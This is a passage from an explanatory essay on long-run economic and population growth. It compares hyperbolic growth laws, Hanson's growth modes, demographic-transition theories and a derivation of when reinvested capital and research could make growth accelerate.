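| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |

If the population that year was 170 million, growth speeds up by almost two thirds. If it was 255 million, growth slows down, and if it was 113 million, growth speeds up more than two and a half times. The Dutch HYDE database of historical population gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for that year, so all three populations are within its range.

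#### Radiocarbon and the Chinese record

Archaeologists also track ancient populations by counting remains that can be dated with radiocarbon. Living things take in radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can date charcoal from a hearth or a bone from a grave. If people in one millennium left twice as many datable remains as people in the one before, there may have been twice as many of them. Older remains have had longer to rot or wash away, so researchers have to correct for that loss.

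Series of this kind, including those for China, tend to show short bursts of growth followed by long periods of flat or falling population. The researchers who compiled them often link the bursts to the start of intensive farming in a region. Garfinkel considers these the best-grounded data available and finds them "at least weakly in tension" with hyperbolic growth. However, he worked mainly from published graphs and did not run statistical tests on the underlying dates.

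Regional bursts of population growth do not establish whether world population also grew in bursts. If farming took hold in China, Europe and Africa at different times, several steep regional rises could add up to a smoother global one. Archaeological remains are also an uncertain guide to population during the shift to farming, when estimates matter most, because people who settle down to farm build different houses, light different fires and bury their dead differently.

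### Replies to Garfinkel

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised that last doubt about radiocarbon dates in a comment on Garfinkel's review. He agreed that the population figures between the years 1 and 1500 are probably too poor to show whether growth accelerated, but he did not accept that this favours a few sudden jumps over continuous acceleration.

One of his reasons is that only about a third of the evidence is in dispute. If growth depends on the size of the economy, a period's importance depends on how much the economy grew in it, not how many years it lasted. By that standard, the periods before 10,000 BC, from 10,000 BC to 1500, and since 1500 each provide about a third of the evidence. Discarding the middle third still leaves the rapid acceleration of the past five centuries, which rests on much better data.

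Christiano also objected that a theory of separate jumps has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit the data better even if it is false. He had fitted curves to simulated histories in which growth accelerated continuously but noisily, and two exponential curves joined together often fitted well even though there was no jump. He thought the Chinese record looked compatible with continuous acceleration with a reasonable amount of noise.

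The growth since 1500 is his strongest evidence, because it sped up over several centuries instead of switching from one constant rate to another. Garfinkel answered that a change from farming to industry could itself take centuries and spread unevenly. Potatoes and maize also raised population after explorers brought them from the Americas to Europe, Asia and Africa after 1500, so some of the apparent acceleration may be due to chance.

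#### Testing for 1 or for more than 0

Garfinkel had defined the hypothesis as growth in proportion to size, which means B = 1. Roodman replied that this was the wrong value to test. His own estimate of 0.55 is well below 1 and still leads to a singularity, so evidence against B = 1 does little to show whether history points to one. The better test is whether B is above 0. Garfinkel agreed. He had concentrated on B = 1 partly because the radiocarbon graphs are too crude to distinguish a small positive B from 0.

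Garfinkel had also fitted the growth law to the older population estimates for 10,000 BC to 1700. The confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth (B = 0) but excludes Kremer's value of 1 and, narrowly, Roodman's 0.55. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, B usually came out above 0, but mainly because of the single interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC. All of these results depend on the accuracy of the underlying estimates.

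Roodman also complained that Garfinkel never said how large or persistent the random departures from a trend might be. Without that, nobody can judge how well a curve fits, since any curve fits if the errors can be arbitrarily large and persistent.

Much of the disagreement between Garfinkel and Roodman comes from their different aims. Garfinkel mainly wanted to test Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution. Every theory has to account for faster growth after 1700, so only the earlier data can show whether Kremer's is better than its rivals. Roodman wanted a forecast, so he had no reason to discard the data after 1700, which are the best available.

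However, using all the data can make a single increase in the growth rate look like continuing acceleration. If an economy did not grow at all until 1700 and then grew by exactly 2% a year, fitting the growth law to its whole history would give a B well above 0 and a date for the singularity, even though its growth rate had changed only once and might never change again. Roodman's statistical tests reject constant exponential growth since 10,000 BC, which hardly anyone believes in, but they do not compare his model with a single increase in the growth rate.

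### A sequence of exponential modes

Twenty years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had modeled an alternative in which growth is exponential most of the time but occasionally jumps to a much faster exponential rate.

Such a change can happen the way farmers outgrew foragers, only faster. Suppose an economy doubles every thousand years, but a new sector that makes up a thousandth of its output doubles every ten. At first the new sector adds only 0.007 percentage points to annual growth. A century later it is as large as the rest of the economy, and the whole economy is growing by about 3.6% a year.

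Hanson fitted world product since two million BC with three growth modes. He let each transition be sharp or gradual, depending on how much the new way of producing things replaced the old one. In his fit, the change from hunting to farming was sharp, since both competed for the same land and labour, while the change to industry was much more gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Growth of world product during the mode |
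|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | at least 590-fold so far |

By his measure, the modes had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. That comparison overstates the modes' advantage, because they have eight adjustable numbers (three starting levels, three growth rates and two settings for the transitions), while a hyperbola has two or three.

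The 6.3-year doubling time looks too short for an economy that has been taking 15 years or more to double. Hanson's explanation was that the world was still in the middle of a slow transition. In his formula, when two modes contribute equally, the overall growth rate is the average of their rates. That gives about 5.5% growth for 2020, while the average for 2000 to 2019 was 3.7%. His model, like Roodman's, predicted faster growth than the world has had.

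Hanson tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1900. It predicted that world product would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. A simpler version, a sum of four exponentials, predicted 35-fold growth. But Hanson could not match one of the four, which had a doubling time of 58 years, to anything in history.

#### Why modes can also predict a jump

The farming economy doubled about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If the next growth mode brings a similar speedup, the economy will double roughly every two weeks. The abstract of a later version of Hanson's paper describes the doubling time as "measured in days, not years". In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson a little more cautiously expects the economy to double every month or faster,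 within a century or so.

The timing is less certain than the speed. If the industrial mode had ended after as much growth as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's other comparisons of the modes give dates between 2067 and 2120. Both the speed and the timing are extrapolated from two transitions, or three if the growth of animal brains over the previous 550 million years counts as an earlier mode.

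Roodman observes that if the jumps went on forever, they would also lead to a singularity. If each new mode lasted eight doublings and grew 150 times faster than the one before, a mode that doubled every two weeks would end after 16 weeks. The next would double about every two hours and end within a day, and all the later modes together would take only minutes more. Hanson considered such an endless series unreasonable and asked only whether there might be one more jump.

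Rejecting a continuous law therefore does not rule out another acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* makes this point using Hanson's paper as an example. Garfinkel allows that someone who simply counts the two past jumps might put the probability of at least one more above 50%. But that count does not indicate when another jump would happen, and he thinks the weak historical evidence for hyperbolic growth leaves less reason to expect an explosion than many people had supposed.

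### Slow acceleration, then a break

The physicist Victor Yakovenko's recent analysis of population divides the period from 10,000 BC to 2023 into four stages. His account is between those that describe growth with one continuous law and those that describe it as a set of jumps.

Until about 3000 BC, population in his fit grows almost exponentially, doubling every 1,900 years or so. It then speeds up gently. A single rule describes both stages:

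growth rate of N = (1/2,800) × (1 + N/390 million)

where N is the number of people and the growth rate is per year. While there are far fewer than 390 million people, the second part of the bracket hardly matters and growth is nearly constant at 0.036% a year. At 390 million, which the fit reaches in 1191, the rate has doubled. This rule also leads to a singularity, but not until 3130. If it still held, there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

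Around 1693 the data shift from this curve to a steeper one. With Yakovenko's numbers, his two formulas imply that growth jumped from about 0.09% a year to 0.39%. The new curve soon becomes the hyperbola that points to 2030, and it fits until about 2000. Yakovenko attributes the break to fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population between 1700 and 2000. But both rose quickly with industrialization and would have risen together anyway, so this does not show that fossil fuels caused the change.

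His early stages depend on the same doubtful sources everyone else uses. The figures before 1800 come from HYDE, which draws on McEvedy and Jones, among others. If they assumed a constant growth rate for ancient times, as Guinnane suspects, the near-exponential growth before 3000 BC may only reflect that assumption. The break around 1700 is more reliable because it is large and the figures on either side are better.

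Fits to population alone also disagree about the strength of the acceleration. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that later researchers who repeated von Foerster's 1960 fit with more data got powers between 0.7 and 1, compared with his 0.99. These correspond to a B between 1 and 1.4, about two or three times what Roodman found for population with his method. The choice of statistical method can evidently change the exponent by more than Roodman's standard error suggests.

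#### The peak in 2030

To avoid the singularity, Yakovenko replaced the last part of the hyperbola with a curve that peaks in the singularity year and then declines. It reaches 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations' 2024 projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s.

World population is around 8.3 billion and has already passed the maximum Yakovenko predicted, several years before he expected the peak, though he used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's. The steep fall after the peak follows from his formula, which makes the decline mirror the rise. The data to 2023 don't require that symmetry. He expects his main findings to hold even if the peak comes a decade or two later, and they don't depend on the date being right. Population growth is clearly no longer hyperbolic. Roodman notes that the annual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and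 had halved by 2020.

### Which claims survive the noise

Even without ancient data, we can tell that population growth must have accelerated at some point. At 1% a year, two people would become 8 billion in about 2,200 years. Humans have existed far longer than that, so for most of their history their numbers must have grown much more slowly than in the twentieth century.

The figures are also good enough to place a large part of the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution. In Yakovenko's data, population grew by an average of 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to 1693 and by 0.80% a year from then until 2023. No plausible error in the estimates is large enough to explain this difference. If the true population in 10,000 BC was up to ten times larger or smaller, the earlier rate was still between 0.02% and 0.06%. The uncertainty in HYDE's estimate for 1700 is 25% either way, which would leave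 the later rate between 0.73% and 0.89%.

Before 1700, differences in growth rates are much smaller and harder to measure because the population estimates have much larger errors. Whether growth appears to have sped up between the ancient world and the Middle Ages depends on a population figure for the year 1 that could easily be wrong by half. The data can't distinguish a low B throughout from constant growth, or from bursts of growth as farming spread. Kremer's B of 1 fits the early estimates worst in Garfinkel's analysis, but those estimates are too weak to rule it out firmly.

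Roodman's exponent is therefore a reasonable summary of how much growth has changed since 10,000 BC, but it is poor evidence that a single law produced the change. The forecast for 2047 depends on that law having held throughout the period and still holding now. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the law predicts, and the data for these years are far better than for any ancient period.

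## Why rising output stopped producing more people

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts immediately to every improvement in technology, but real populations take time to grow. Even societies with the highest birth rates have only about one birth a year for every twenty people, and some of those babies die. Technological progress has no such limit, so if a growing population keeps speeding up discovery, technology must eventually improve faster than population can grow, and income per person then rises.

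### Deaths fell first, then births

In Western Europe, the link between rising output and population growth weakened over centuries. Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, estimate that total output there grew 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and 0.6% a year between 1700 and 1820. Population growth absorbed two thirds of the increase in both periods, so income per person rose by only 0.1% and then 0.2% a year. Population grew 40% as fast as output from 1820 to 1870, and only 20% as fast from 1929 to 1990.

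People who ate better lived longer. Galor and Weil cite figures showing that life expectancy at birth rose from 33 to 40 years in England and from 25 to 40 in France between the 1740s and the 1840s. Higher incomes also encouraged marriage, which at first raised birth rates. With birth rates up and death rates down, population grew faster, much as Malthus would have expected.

Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875, and from about 1880 it was falling in most of the richest countries. Annual births per thousand English women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Incomes were still rising, so the old link between income and births had reversed. Death rates had fallen before birth rates did, and this sequence is called the demographic transition.

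World population growth kept speeding up for most of another century, reaching about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s. It has since fallen by more than half. The population grew from about 7.8 billion at the start of 2020 to about 8.3 billion now, or roughly 0.9% a year. On the straight line Kremer fitted to the historical data, a population of this size would grow by more than 4% a year.

#### When population will peak

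The United Nations' 2024 projection has population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The Austrian newspaper Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* still gave the same peak in July 2026. In AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*, the head of the UN's population division put the chance of a peak this century at about 80%. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* notes that the UN had put it at 30% a decade earlier.

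The world total combines very different national trends. A quarter of humanity already lives in countries whose population has peaked. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the population of nine countries, including Niger and Somalia, will double between 2024 and 2054.

The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author expect population to peak much earlier and lower, at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese-language article about their August 2026 paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that women worldwide now have about 2.2 children each, or fewer. That may be below replacement level, the number at which one generation of women replaces itself, which is about 2.1 where death rates are low and slightly higher elsewhere. Population would keep growing for another thirty years because the large generations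 already born have not finished having children.

Much depends on whether fertility levels off. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author find it still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting halt in any. But their forecast for population growth is close to the UN's. They expect population to grow by an average of about 0.3% a year from now until it peaks, compared with about 0.4% in the UN's forecast.

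### How acceleration ends itself

The fuller version of Kremer's model already contains a slowdown. In it, population growth depends on income, and he writes the relationship as n(y). It is negative when people are starving and zero at the subsistence income, ȳ. It rises to a maximum at some higher income, y*, and falls beyond that. Income can stay constant only if population keeps pace with technology, which requires

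n(y) = (1/f) × growth rate of A = (g/f) × L

The right side rises as population, L, grows, but the left side can never exceed n(y*). While the population is small, income rises slowly to whatever level produces the required population growth. Once (g/f) × L is greater than n(y*), no income level can produce that growth. Technology then advances faster than population growth can offset, so income rises past y* and population growth starts to fall.

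Kremer's world data give a rough idea of when this should happen. At 0.52 percentage points of growth per billion people, population growth would reach its maximum of 2.1% a year at about 4 billion people, and beyond that population could no longer keep up. The world passed 4 billion in the mid-1970s, a few years after population growth actually peaked. The dates are close partly because the data used to estimate the 0.52 include the 1960s.

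In this version of the model, population would stay finite even if birth rates had never fallen. Because n(y) has a maximum, population can't grow faster than n(y*), whatever happens to technology. At 2.1% a year, it would double every 33 years, which is only exponential growth. The singularity in Kremer's simple model comes from the assumption that population adjusts instantly.

What happens after the peak depends on n(y) at very high incomes. The population eventually shrinks towards zero if n(y) settles below zero, and keeps growing exponentially if n(y) settles above zero. In the second case, if ideas also never get harder to find (β = 0), the growth rate of technology rises in proportion to population, without limit. Technology then grows super-exponentially, but there is no singularity because population is finite at every date.

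Kremer assumes that population growth falls at high incomes. He cites studies showing that it does and theories of why it might, but his model does not explain it. In 1993 the slowdown was hard to establish statistically. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, he found little evidence of a break in 1970. He argued that the recent dip in growth differed from earlier ones because it came from higher incomes, not war or plague. Three more decades of slowing growth have since made the break unmistakable.

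### Production that needs no land

In Kremer's model, production always requires land, so population growth makes people poorer unless technology improves. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, add a way to make the same product without land. Farms use land, labour and capital, with weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, while factories use only labour and capital, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Productivity rises by about 0.09% a year on farms and 1.2% a year in factories. The model takes both rates as given.

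In this model, factories are at first too unproductive to make a profit while paying farm wages. As long as everyone farms, population growth holds wages and the return on capital constant, so the productivity a factory needs to break even is constant too. Potential factory productivity improves every year even if nobody builds a factory, so it must eventually pass the break-even point, making an industrial revolution inevitable. Workers and capital then move to factories, and within three 35-year generations farms employ less than 1% of either.

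After that, a larger workforce needs more machines, which people can make, but hardly any more land, which is in fixed supply. Population growth therefore pulls incomes back down less and less, and output per worker ends up growing by about 2% a year. Land's declining importance is visible in the United States, where the value of farmland fell from 88% of a year's national output in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

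Hansen and Prescott's theory explains why extra people stopped holding down incomes, but it has to assume that richer people have fewer children. They take the response of population to living standards from historical data. In their model, population growth speeds up until living standards have doubled, when population doubles every 35 years. It then slows, reaching zero when living standards are 18 times their original level. They say their theory is "silent as to why this occurs".

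Population has no effect on technology in their model either, so the model contains no feedback loop that could break. The farming economy grows exponentially, at about 0.3% a year in the version they fit to England. The model also assumes that factory methods improved by 1.2% a year for centuries before anyone used them, which seems doubtful. If discovery depended on the number of people, as Kremer argued, population would help determine when factories became profitable.

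### Fewer children with more schooling

Galor and Weil's explanation for the fall in births starts from an argument by the economist Theodore Schultz. He argued that when farming methods stay the same for generations, children can learn everything they need by watching their parents. But when methods keep changing, their parents' knowledge goes out of date, and schooling becomes more valuable because it helps people judge and use new techniques.

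Schooling takes time, and parents have only so much of it. In the model, once families are comfortably above subsistence, they spend a fixed share of their time on their children, so

number of children = time spent on all children / time needed per child

Suppose a couple spends 40% of their time on children and each child takes 10%, so they can raise four. If schooling doubles the time per child to 20%, they can raise two.

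In a small population, invention is slow and parents have no reason to pay for schooling. Slow population growth gradually raises the rate of invention. When that rate passes a threshold, parents begin to educate their children, who grow up to invent more, which makes schooling even more valuable. At first births rise anyway, because parents near subsistence use their higher incomes to raise more children. Above subsistence this effect disappears while the value of schooling keeps rising, so population growth falls.

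Schooling in England rose as this explanation predicts. People born in 1801–05 averaged 2.3 years of it, those born in 1852–56 averaged 5.2, and those born in 1897–1906 averaged 9.1. But wages were rising at the same time, which made time with children more expensive and could also have reduced births. India provides more direct evidence. New crop varieties raised the return to schooling there during the green revolution, and more children enrolled. This supports the link from technical change to schooling, but not the link from schooling to smaller families.

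The model predicts that population growth will fall, but not whether it will settle above, at or below zero. If it stays positive, education and technical progress keep speeding up, and if it turns negative, they slow down.

None of these explanations fits recent birth trends well. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author find that the decline is increasingly concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated people. They think the richest countries may end up with the highest fertility, though still below replacement. Kremer's model and Hansen and Prescott's can't produce that pattern because they assume a fixed relationship between income and population growth. In Galor and Weil's model, parents respond to the pace of technological change and not to income itself, which helps explain the pattern, but the model still predicts that more schooling goes with smaller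 families.

### Was an industrial revolution inevitable?

In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), the economist Charles Jones simulates an economy from 25,000 BC onward. People in the model produce ideas, farm a fixed amount of land and divide their time between work and raising children. Near subsistence, a higher wage lets them afford more children. At high wages, an hour spent raising children means giving up a lot of consumption, so they have fewer. Death rates also fall as consumption rises. Together, these effects make population growth rise and then fall as people get richer.

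An industrial revolution in his model requires that technical progress can outrun the drag from fixed land. In the notation used earlier, his condition is λ/β > f, which is the same as λ − fβ > 0. That is exactly the condition for B to be above 0 in a Malthusian economy. His main simulation uses λ = 3/4, β = 1/2 and f = 1/3, so

B = 3/4 − (1/3 × 1/2) = 0.58

which happens to be close to the 0.55 that Roodman later estimated from world output. If B were negative, population growth would fade and income would sink back to a Malthusian level, even though invention continued. With B above 0, growth speeds up until population can't keep pace. The acceleration that points to a singularity on paper is also what carries the economy out of the Malthusian regime before it gets there.

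In Jones's model, the date of the industrial revolution also depends on how well inventors are rewarded. He lets the share of output that goes to inventors vary over time to represent property rights and other institutions that reward invention. If that share had stayed at its nineteenth-century level, the industrial revolution would have come more than 300 years later. In his simulation, annual production of new ideas in the twentieth century is about 110,000 times what it was at the start. Population accounts for a factor of 108, the use of old ideas in producing new ones for a factor of about 4, and better rewards for inventors for a factor of 245.

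Jones's estimates of that last factor are uncertain because he had no record of what ancient inventors earned. He assumed a share of 5% for the twentieth century and chose the earlier shares to make the simulated population match the historical estimates. Those earlier shares therefore also reflect anything else that made people more inventive, such as schools or scientific method, and any errors in the population figures.

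Jones's simulation gets the shape of the demographic transition right but not its timing or size. Population growth peaks in 2025, more than half a century late, and population levels off at slightly over 25 billion around 2100. If β is 1 instead of 1/2, population exceeds 250 billion, which Jones calls implausible. The simulation misses partly because its world gets rich too slowly. Average consumption is about $3,100 in 2000, whereas Maddison estimated that actual income per person had already passed $5,100 in 1992, both in 1990 prices. Simulated families therefore keep having many children for longer than real ones did.

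### Two dates for the end of the loop

Some writers date the end of the feedback loop to about 1900 and others, like Slate Star Codex, to about 1960. The earlier date is based on the countries with the most advanced technology. Kremer notes that growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, with no comparable rise since. Jones puts American income per person in the late 1990s at perhaps ten times its level 125 years earlier, which is average growth of about 1.9% a year.

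Income growth in the other rich countries has been only approximately steady. Huang (2017), in *The Postwar Growth Slowdown and the Path of Economic Development*, finds that growth in income per person peaked in the second half of the twentieth century and has slowed in virtually all industrialised countries since the early 1970s. A temporary rise followed by a slowdown is still very different from a growth rate that keeps climbing. Huang places the peak in population growth earlier, near the beginning of that century.

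The later date comes from world totals. World population growth rose from about 0.8% a year at the start of the twentieth century to a peak of 2.0% in the 1960s. Growth in world income per person peaked in the same decade, at 3.1% a year according to Jones's figures, so total output was growing by about 5% a year. Output growth had fallen to about 3% by the 1980s. Kremer's regional estimates help explain the difference between the two dates.

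| Average annual population growth | 1850–75 | 1875–1900 | 1900–25 | 1925–50 | 1950–75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.69% | 0.85% | 0.75% | 0.37% | 0.84% |
| China | −0.19% | 0.54% | 0.44% | 0.43% | 1.39% |
| India | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.52% | 1.20% | 2.21% |

Europe's population growth rate peaked before 1900 and did not quite return to that level even in the recovery after the Second World War. India's growth rate then quadrupled. Between 1950 and 1975, India's population grew more than two and a half times as fast as Europe's ever had in these figures, although India was still poor. Galor and Weil attribute growth of this kind to imported medicine, which cut death rates in poor countries long before their own incomes or inventions could have.

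Both dates therefore mark real changes. By around 1900, the countries at the frontier had stopped turning most of their extra output into people, and their income growth had stopped accelerating. Elsewhere, population growth kept accelerating until the 1960s, but much of that was the delayed effect of techniques already discovered, so it is weaker evidence that the whole loop, from people to new ideas and back to people, was still speeding up. When von Foerster and his colleagues published their formula in 1960, birth rates in the richest countries had begun to fall about eighty years earlier, but rapid population growth in poorer countries was hiding the change in the world total.

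## What changes when output is reinvested in capital instead of people

Countries that no longer used most of their extra output to support population growth still invested some of it in factories, railways and machines. Capital grows when output grows, as population once did, so it could in principle have replaced population in the feedback loop. Whether it did depends on how much output additional machines produce when the number of workers stays the same, and on whether a richer economy does more research.

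### Solow's model

Economists usually start from a model that the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956. A common version looks like the earlier formula for a farming economy:

Y = A · K^(1−f) · L^f

K is capital, the input that now grows with output. L is labour, which replaces land as the input that doesn't, so f is now labour's weight in production. In the textbook chapter *Growth*, Boppart and Klenow put capital's share of costs in American private business at 0.34 for 1948 to 2020, which makes f about two thirds.

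With that value, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%, and doubling output takes eight times as many machines. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year with 200 units of capital, invests a fifth of its output, and loses 5% of its capital each year. It buys 20 units of new capital and loses 10, so its capital grows by 5%. By the time it has 400 units of capital, it produces 126, buys 25 and loses 20, so its capital grows by only 1.3%. Growth stops at 566 units of capital and 141 of output, because all the investment then goes to replacing what wears out. If the economy invested twice as large a share of its output, growth would still stop, but at 41% higher output.

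Solow avoided this dead end by letting technology improve at a steady rate that the model doesn't explain. Output per worker then grows 1/f times as fast as technology, because better technology raises output and some of that output is reinvested in machines. Technology that improves by 1.2% a year raises output per worker by 1.8% a year. Growth can continue forever but can't speed up, because extra output doesn't affect technology or the number of workers. Solow disliked models in which a quantity reaches infinity in a finite time, which he distinguished from growing past every limit eventually.

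American data support Solow's view that capital alone could not have sustained growth. Boppart and Klenow find that output per hour grew by 2.37% a year between 1948 and 2020. Of that, 0.21 percentage points came from capital growing faster than output, 0.38 from education and 1.79 from technology. Their method credits technology with the growth from machines that firms bought because technology had improved. That is the right method here, because without better technology firms would eventually have had no reason to keep adding machines.

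### Research that runs on people or on goods

In Kremer's model, research effort depends only on the number of people. If that is still true, growing richer doesn't increase research effort. As Scott Alexander puts it in *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, "tractors can't invent things". Suppose a country spends 3% of its output on researchers' pay, and better technology doubles its output while its population stays the same. Wages double too, so the 3% now pays the same number of researchers twice as much.

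Research also uses laboratories, chemicals, telescopes and computers, and a richer economy can make more of these with the same workforce. In "lab equipment" models, some economists assume that research uses only ordinary goods. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call this assumption unrealistic but convenient. People still make the equipment in these models, but they make more of it as technology improves, whereas in Kremer's model an hour of a researcher's time counts as the same effort in any century.

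Most real research lies somewhere in between, and a simple way to write this is

research effort = E^θ · S^(1−θ)

where E is equipment and other goods, S is the number of researchers, and θ is the reinvested share of research. When θ is 0, research runs only on people, and when it is 1, only on goods. If research used machines and people in the same mix as the rest of the economy, θ would be about one third.

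Roodman's example shows how much depends on which inputs grow. His economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles every input. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The economy can now add four units to each input instead of one, which raises every input from 2 to 6 and output to 6 × 6 = 36.

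The top row of the table continues Roodman's example for another generation. The other two rows leave out skills and hold labour at one unit, with a weight of two thirds. In the middle row, each unit of output invested in technology still adds the same amount of it. In the bottom row, a constant number of researchers adds one unit of technology per generation.

| What grows with output | Start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 |
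|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and all other inputs | 1 | 4 | 36 | 1,764 |
| Technology and capital | 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 27 |
| Capital only | 1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 |

In the middle row, output grows 2.5-fold, then 3-fold, then 3.7-fold, so growth still speeds up, but far less than when labour grows too. In the bottom row, output grows 2.5-fold, then 2-fold, then 1.7-fold, so growth slows even though the economy keeps buying machines.

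### The growth exponent with a constant population

The same comparison works for any values of λ, β, θ and f. Hold the population constant, so that the numbers of workers and researchers are constant too, and assume that capital keeps pace with output. K is then a fixed multiple of Y, and the production formula becomes

Y = constant × A · Y^(1−f)

Dividing both sides by Y^(1−f) gives

Y^f = constant × A

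Output therefore grows 1/f times as fast as technology, and A^β rises in proportion to Y^(fβ). On the research side, equipment grows in proportion to output, so research effort rises as Y^θ. Research effort raises the rate of discovery with an exponent of λ, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to Y^(λθ)/Y^(fβ). Output obeys the growth law

growth rate of Y = s · Y^(λθ − fβ)

and the growth exponent is

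B = λθ − fβ

This formula combines standard assumptions about production, saving and research. Trammell and Korinek give an equivalent condition for B > 0, ξ/(1 − α) > β, where ξ is λθ and 1 − α is f, and they call any growth that meets it hyperbolic. They also note that Kremer's model is the same with people in place of capital. In a Malthusian economy the number of researchers grows with output, so θ is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier B = λ − fβ.

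The table gives B when λ is 1.

| Economy | θ | f | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Modern, research bought wholly as goods | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | −1 |
| Modern, research partly on equipment | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −1.67 |
| Modern, research only on people | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | −0.67 | −1 | −2 |

If θ is one third, B is positive only when β is below 0.5. In the bottom row, B is positive only when β is below 0, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier.

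#### Why the exponent falls

The fixed factor is larger in the second row than in the first. Doubling output took a 26% improvement in technology in Kremer's economy, but it takes 59% in a modern economy, where the workforce stays the same. If β is 1, ideas get 59% harder to find while research effort doubles, so the growth rate rises by a factor of only 2/1.59 = 1.26, compared with 1.59 in Kremer's economy.

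Compared with the second row, the economy in the third row reinvests in fewer of the inputs that research needs. When output doubles, equipment doubles but the number of researchers stays the same, so research effort rises by only 26%. Ideas become 59% harder to find, so the growth rate falls by about a fifth.

The exponent fell because labour, once the main reinvested factor, became the main fixed one. Land has little to do with the change. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in today's economy at under 5%, against the third that Kremer assumed for land. If both people and machines still grew with output, f would be only about 0.05, and with β at 1, B would be about 0.95. A modern economy that turned its output into people as readily as a medieval one did would therefore accelerate faster than the economy in Kremer's model.

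#### From a singularity to slowing growth

Growth can therefore change completely even when the process that produces ideas stays the same. If β is 1 and each economy starts at 2% growth, the Malthusian economy reaches a singularity in 75 years, and the modern one that buys all its research as goods reaches it in 150. If θ is one third, the modern economy slows down instead, and after a century it is growing by 1.2% a year. If β is 1.5, the Malthusian economy reaches a singularity in 100 years, while the modern one that buys all its research as goods keeps growing at 2% a year forever.

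When B is negative, the growth rate falls toward zero but never reaches it. At −1, for instance, the economy adds the same amount of output every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model like Solow's in which research uses both goods and researchers, and finds a threshold of the same form. Because old knowledge also becomes obsolete in this model, an economy on the steady path below the threshold does not grow if its population is constant, though a growing population can sustain growth by supplying more researchers.

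In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) applies the same reasoning to modern history. He argues that capital and technology continued to increase each other after births began to fall around 1880, but that this feedback was too weak to accelerate growth without labour as part of it.

The record since then gives some support to the lower rows of the table. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year since 1900, which makes people about 11 times richer in 120 years. If B had been 0.33, an 11-fold rise in output would have more than doubled the growth rate, even with no population growth. This is evidence against the combination of a β of 1 and research bought wholly as goods, but it can't show whether θ is lower or β is higher.

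The value of β also depends on how economists measure technology. Here A multiplies all output, but Boppart and Klenow, like many others, measure technology by how much it multiplies labour. On their scale, the same discoveries make technology grow 1/f times as fast, so an estimate of β made on that scale has to be divided by f before it goes into the formula. If f is two thirds, a β of 1 becomes 1.5.

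### What the formula takes for granted

#### Capital that keeps pace

The derivation assumed that capital grows as fast as output, but building it takes time. When growth speeds up, capital falls relative to output because it was built from the savings of a smaller economy. In the earlier example, the economy saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year. If it grows steadily at 3%, it has capital worth two and a half years of output. At 15% growth it has only one year's worth, and its output is 37% lower than if the ratio had stayed at two and a half.

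This lag weakens the acceleration. In the second row of the table, with β at 1, the effective exponent drops from 0.33 towards 0.25 as growth becomes very fast. But the lag doesn't move the threshold between speeding up and slowing down. Growth is steady at the threshold, so capital keeps pace with output there, and the condition for B to be above 0 stays the same.

#### Equipment that can stand in for researchers

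The formula keeps θ constant however much equipment each researcher has. A second microscope may help a biologist get more done, but a twentieth would probably go unused. If equipment is a poor substitute for researchers, extra equipment helps less and less, and research eventually depends on the number of researchers, as in the bottom row. Trammell and Korinek report that in the economy as a whole, capital replaces labour no more easily than formulas of this type imply, and perhaps less easily. If research is similar, the third row is more likely to overstate the feedback than to understate it.

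#### Research spending that keeps pace

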